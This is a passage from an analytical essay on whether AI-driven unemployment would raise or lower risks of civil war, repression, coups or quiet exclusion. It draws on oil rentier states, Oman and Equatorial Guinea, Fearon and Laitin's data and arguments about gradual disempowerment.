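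States that depend on oil are the usual exception. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income, like rent, comes from owning something valuable and requires little work from most people. Such a government can pay its army and its allies without taxing the public, so people have less reason to demand a say and less leverage if they do. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on AI and power, argues that if governments and companies earned most of their money from AI, they would likewise have little financial reason to pay for schools, health care or decent wages. The effect could be worse than with oil, because oil states still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and AI might do those jobs too.

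The argument implies that people whom the state neglected would have a much stronger grievance but less power to rebel over it. They could not hurt the economy by going on strike, the police would find them more easily, and there would be fewer soldiers who could take their side.

Multiplying grievance by capacity, as in the earlier example of groups A and B, shows how these effects might combine:

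| | Grievance | Capacity to rebel | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI takes jobs, but people still run the police and army | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| AI has taken jobs and runs much of the police and army | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

By the end, people are four times as aggrieved as today but less than half as likely to rebel. The risk is highest in between, when many people have lost their jobs but the state still depends on human soldiers and police. If AI replaced soldiers and police before it caused widespread job losses, that dangerous period might never come. But software now seems to be advancing faster than robots, which suggests office jobs could disappear well before human soldiers are replaced.

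### Is AI really like oil?

In a democracy, a government can neglect people only if they keep voting for it or if their votes stop mattering. Voters don't have to be economically useful to do well. Retired people do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries, and politicians are afraid to cut them. People who lost their jobs to AI could become an even larger bloc of voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as officials rely on AI to draft laws and carry them out. That could happen, but a government that depended on AI for advice could still lose an election for cutting benefits.

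The comparison with pensioners is limited because they paid taxes for decades and have working children who will one day want pensions themselves. A generation that had never had jobs would have no such history of paying taxes and might not have working children.

Oil has also had different effects in different countries. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and it put the money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In 2019, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Today's rich democracies resemble Norway in the 1960s much more than they resemble a typical oil state.

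A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the forum LessWrong that comparing Norway with the Congo proves little, because the two differ in so many other ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each from the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

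The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think the difference is that some rulers had to fear a revolt. Oman's government was fighting rebels in its southern province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, so it had good reason to buy support. This answers the claim that oil always leads to neglect, but it makes the argument about AI more worrying. If fear of revolt makes such rulers generous, a ruler whom AI had made safe from revolt could neglect the public. Democracies would have to rely on elections, rather than fear of revolt, to keep their governments generous.

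The comparison with oil also gives a rough estimate of the risk. In Fearon and Laitin's data, oil exporters had a little more than twice the odds of civil war. If living off AI had the same effect, a rich country's ten-year risk would rise from 1% to about 2%. Even 2% may be too high, because rich countries have the strong bureaucracies that oil exporters tend to lack. They would keep these bureaucracies at first, but over several decades the bureaucracies could decay or be replaced by AI.

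Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people push back. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI security forces would hold off a revolution, and they give little attention to what people would do before such forces existed. Unions, courts, voters and rival companies could change how AI spreads. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, could slow the use of AI or control what people hear about it in ways that no Western government could.

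### Repression, coups and quiet exclusion

Under several of these arguments, civil war becomes less likely while other bad outcomes become more likely.

| What AI does to power | Outcome that becomes more likely |
|---|---|
| Strengthens the state, and voters keep control of it | Higher taxes on AI profits and payments to people without work |
| Strengthens the state, and voters lose control of it | Repression or quiet exclusion |
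| Puts revenue and security forces in the hands of a few people | A coup |
| Weakens the state compared with companies and armed groups | Private security, local violence and, at worst, civil war |

Repression is the most familiar danger. A government that expected trouble from displaced workers could watch organisers, block their messages and arrest them early. Such repression has sometimes turned a peaceful movement into an armed one, as it did in South Africa, but with AI it might succeed in preventing revolt. Repressive states have stayed free of civil war before, while they had overwhelming force behind them. Fearon and Laitin could not estimate the effect of belonging to the Soviet bloc before 1991, because their data show no civil war starting in the bloc in those years. They attribute this to Soviet support for the bloc's governments, and few people would take it as evidence that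 Eastern Europeans were content.

People who wanted the revenue from AI could attempt a coup, as could officers who thought the government was failing. Houle found that unequal developing countries had more coups but not more civil wars, which fits this possibility, although rich democracies have had very few coups. A coup that only partly succeeded could still lead to a civil war, as in Spain.

Quiet exclusion would involve much less force. People would keep their vote and perhaps a basic income, but the economy would not need them and the government would have little reason to listen. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, explores, as an unlikely but serious risk, a more extreme version in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho's closest precedent is what colonialism did to the cultures of indigenous societies. Many colonised peoples fought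 back for decades, however, and they usually lost because the other side had better weapons and more money. Exclusion would avoid war only if people had enough to live on or saw no chance of winning, and researchers who count civil wars would classify both cases as peace.

Civil war becomes more likely mainly where AI weakens the state. For that to happen in a rich country, companies would have to keep the government from taxing most of the profits from AI, armed groups would have to gain more from cheap technology than the police did, and the government would have to become unable to pay either its security forces or the unemployed. Any one of these could happen without leading to war. A poorer state that lost its wage taxes and had no AI industry of its own would be much closer to meeting all three conditions, so job losses from AI may threaten peace most in countries that do little to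 develop AI.
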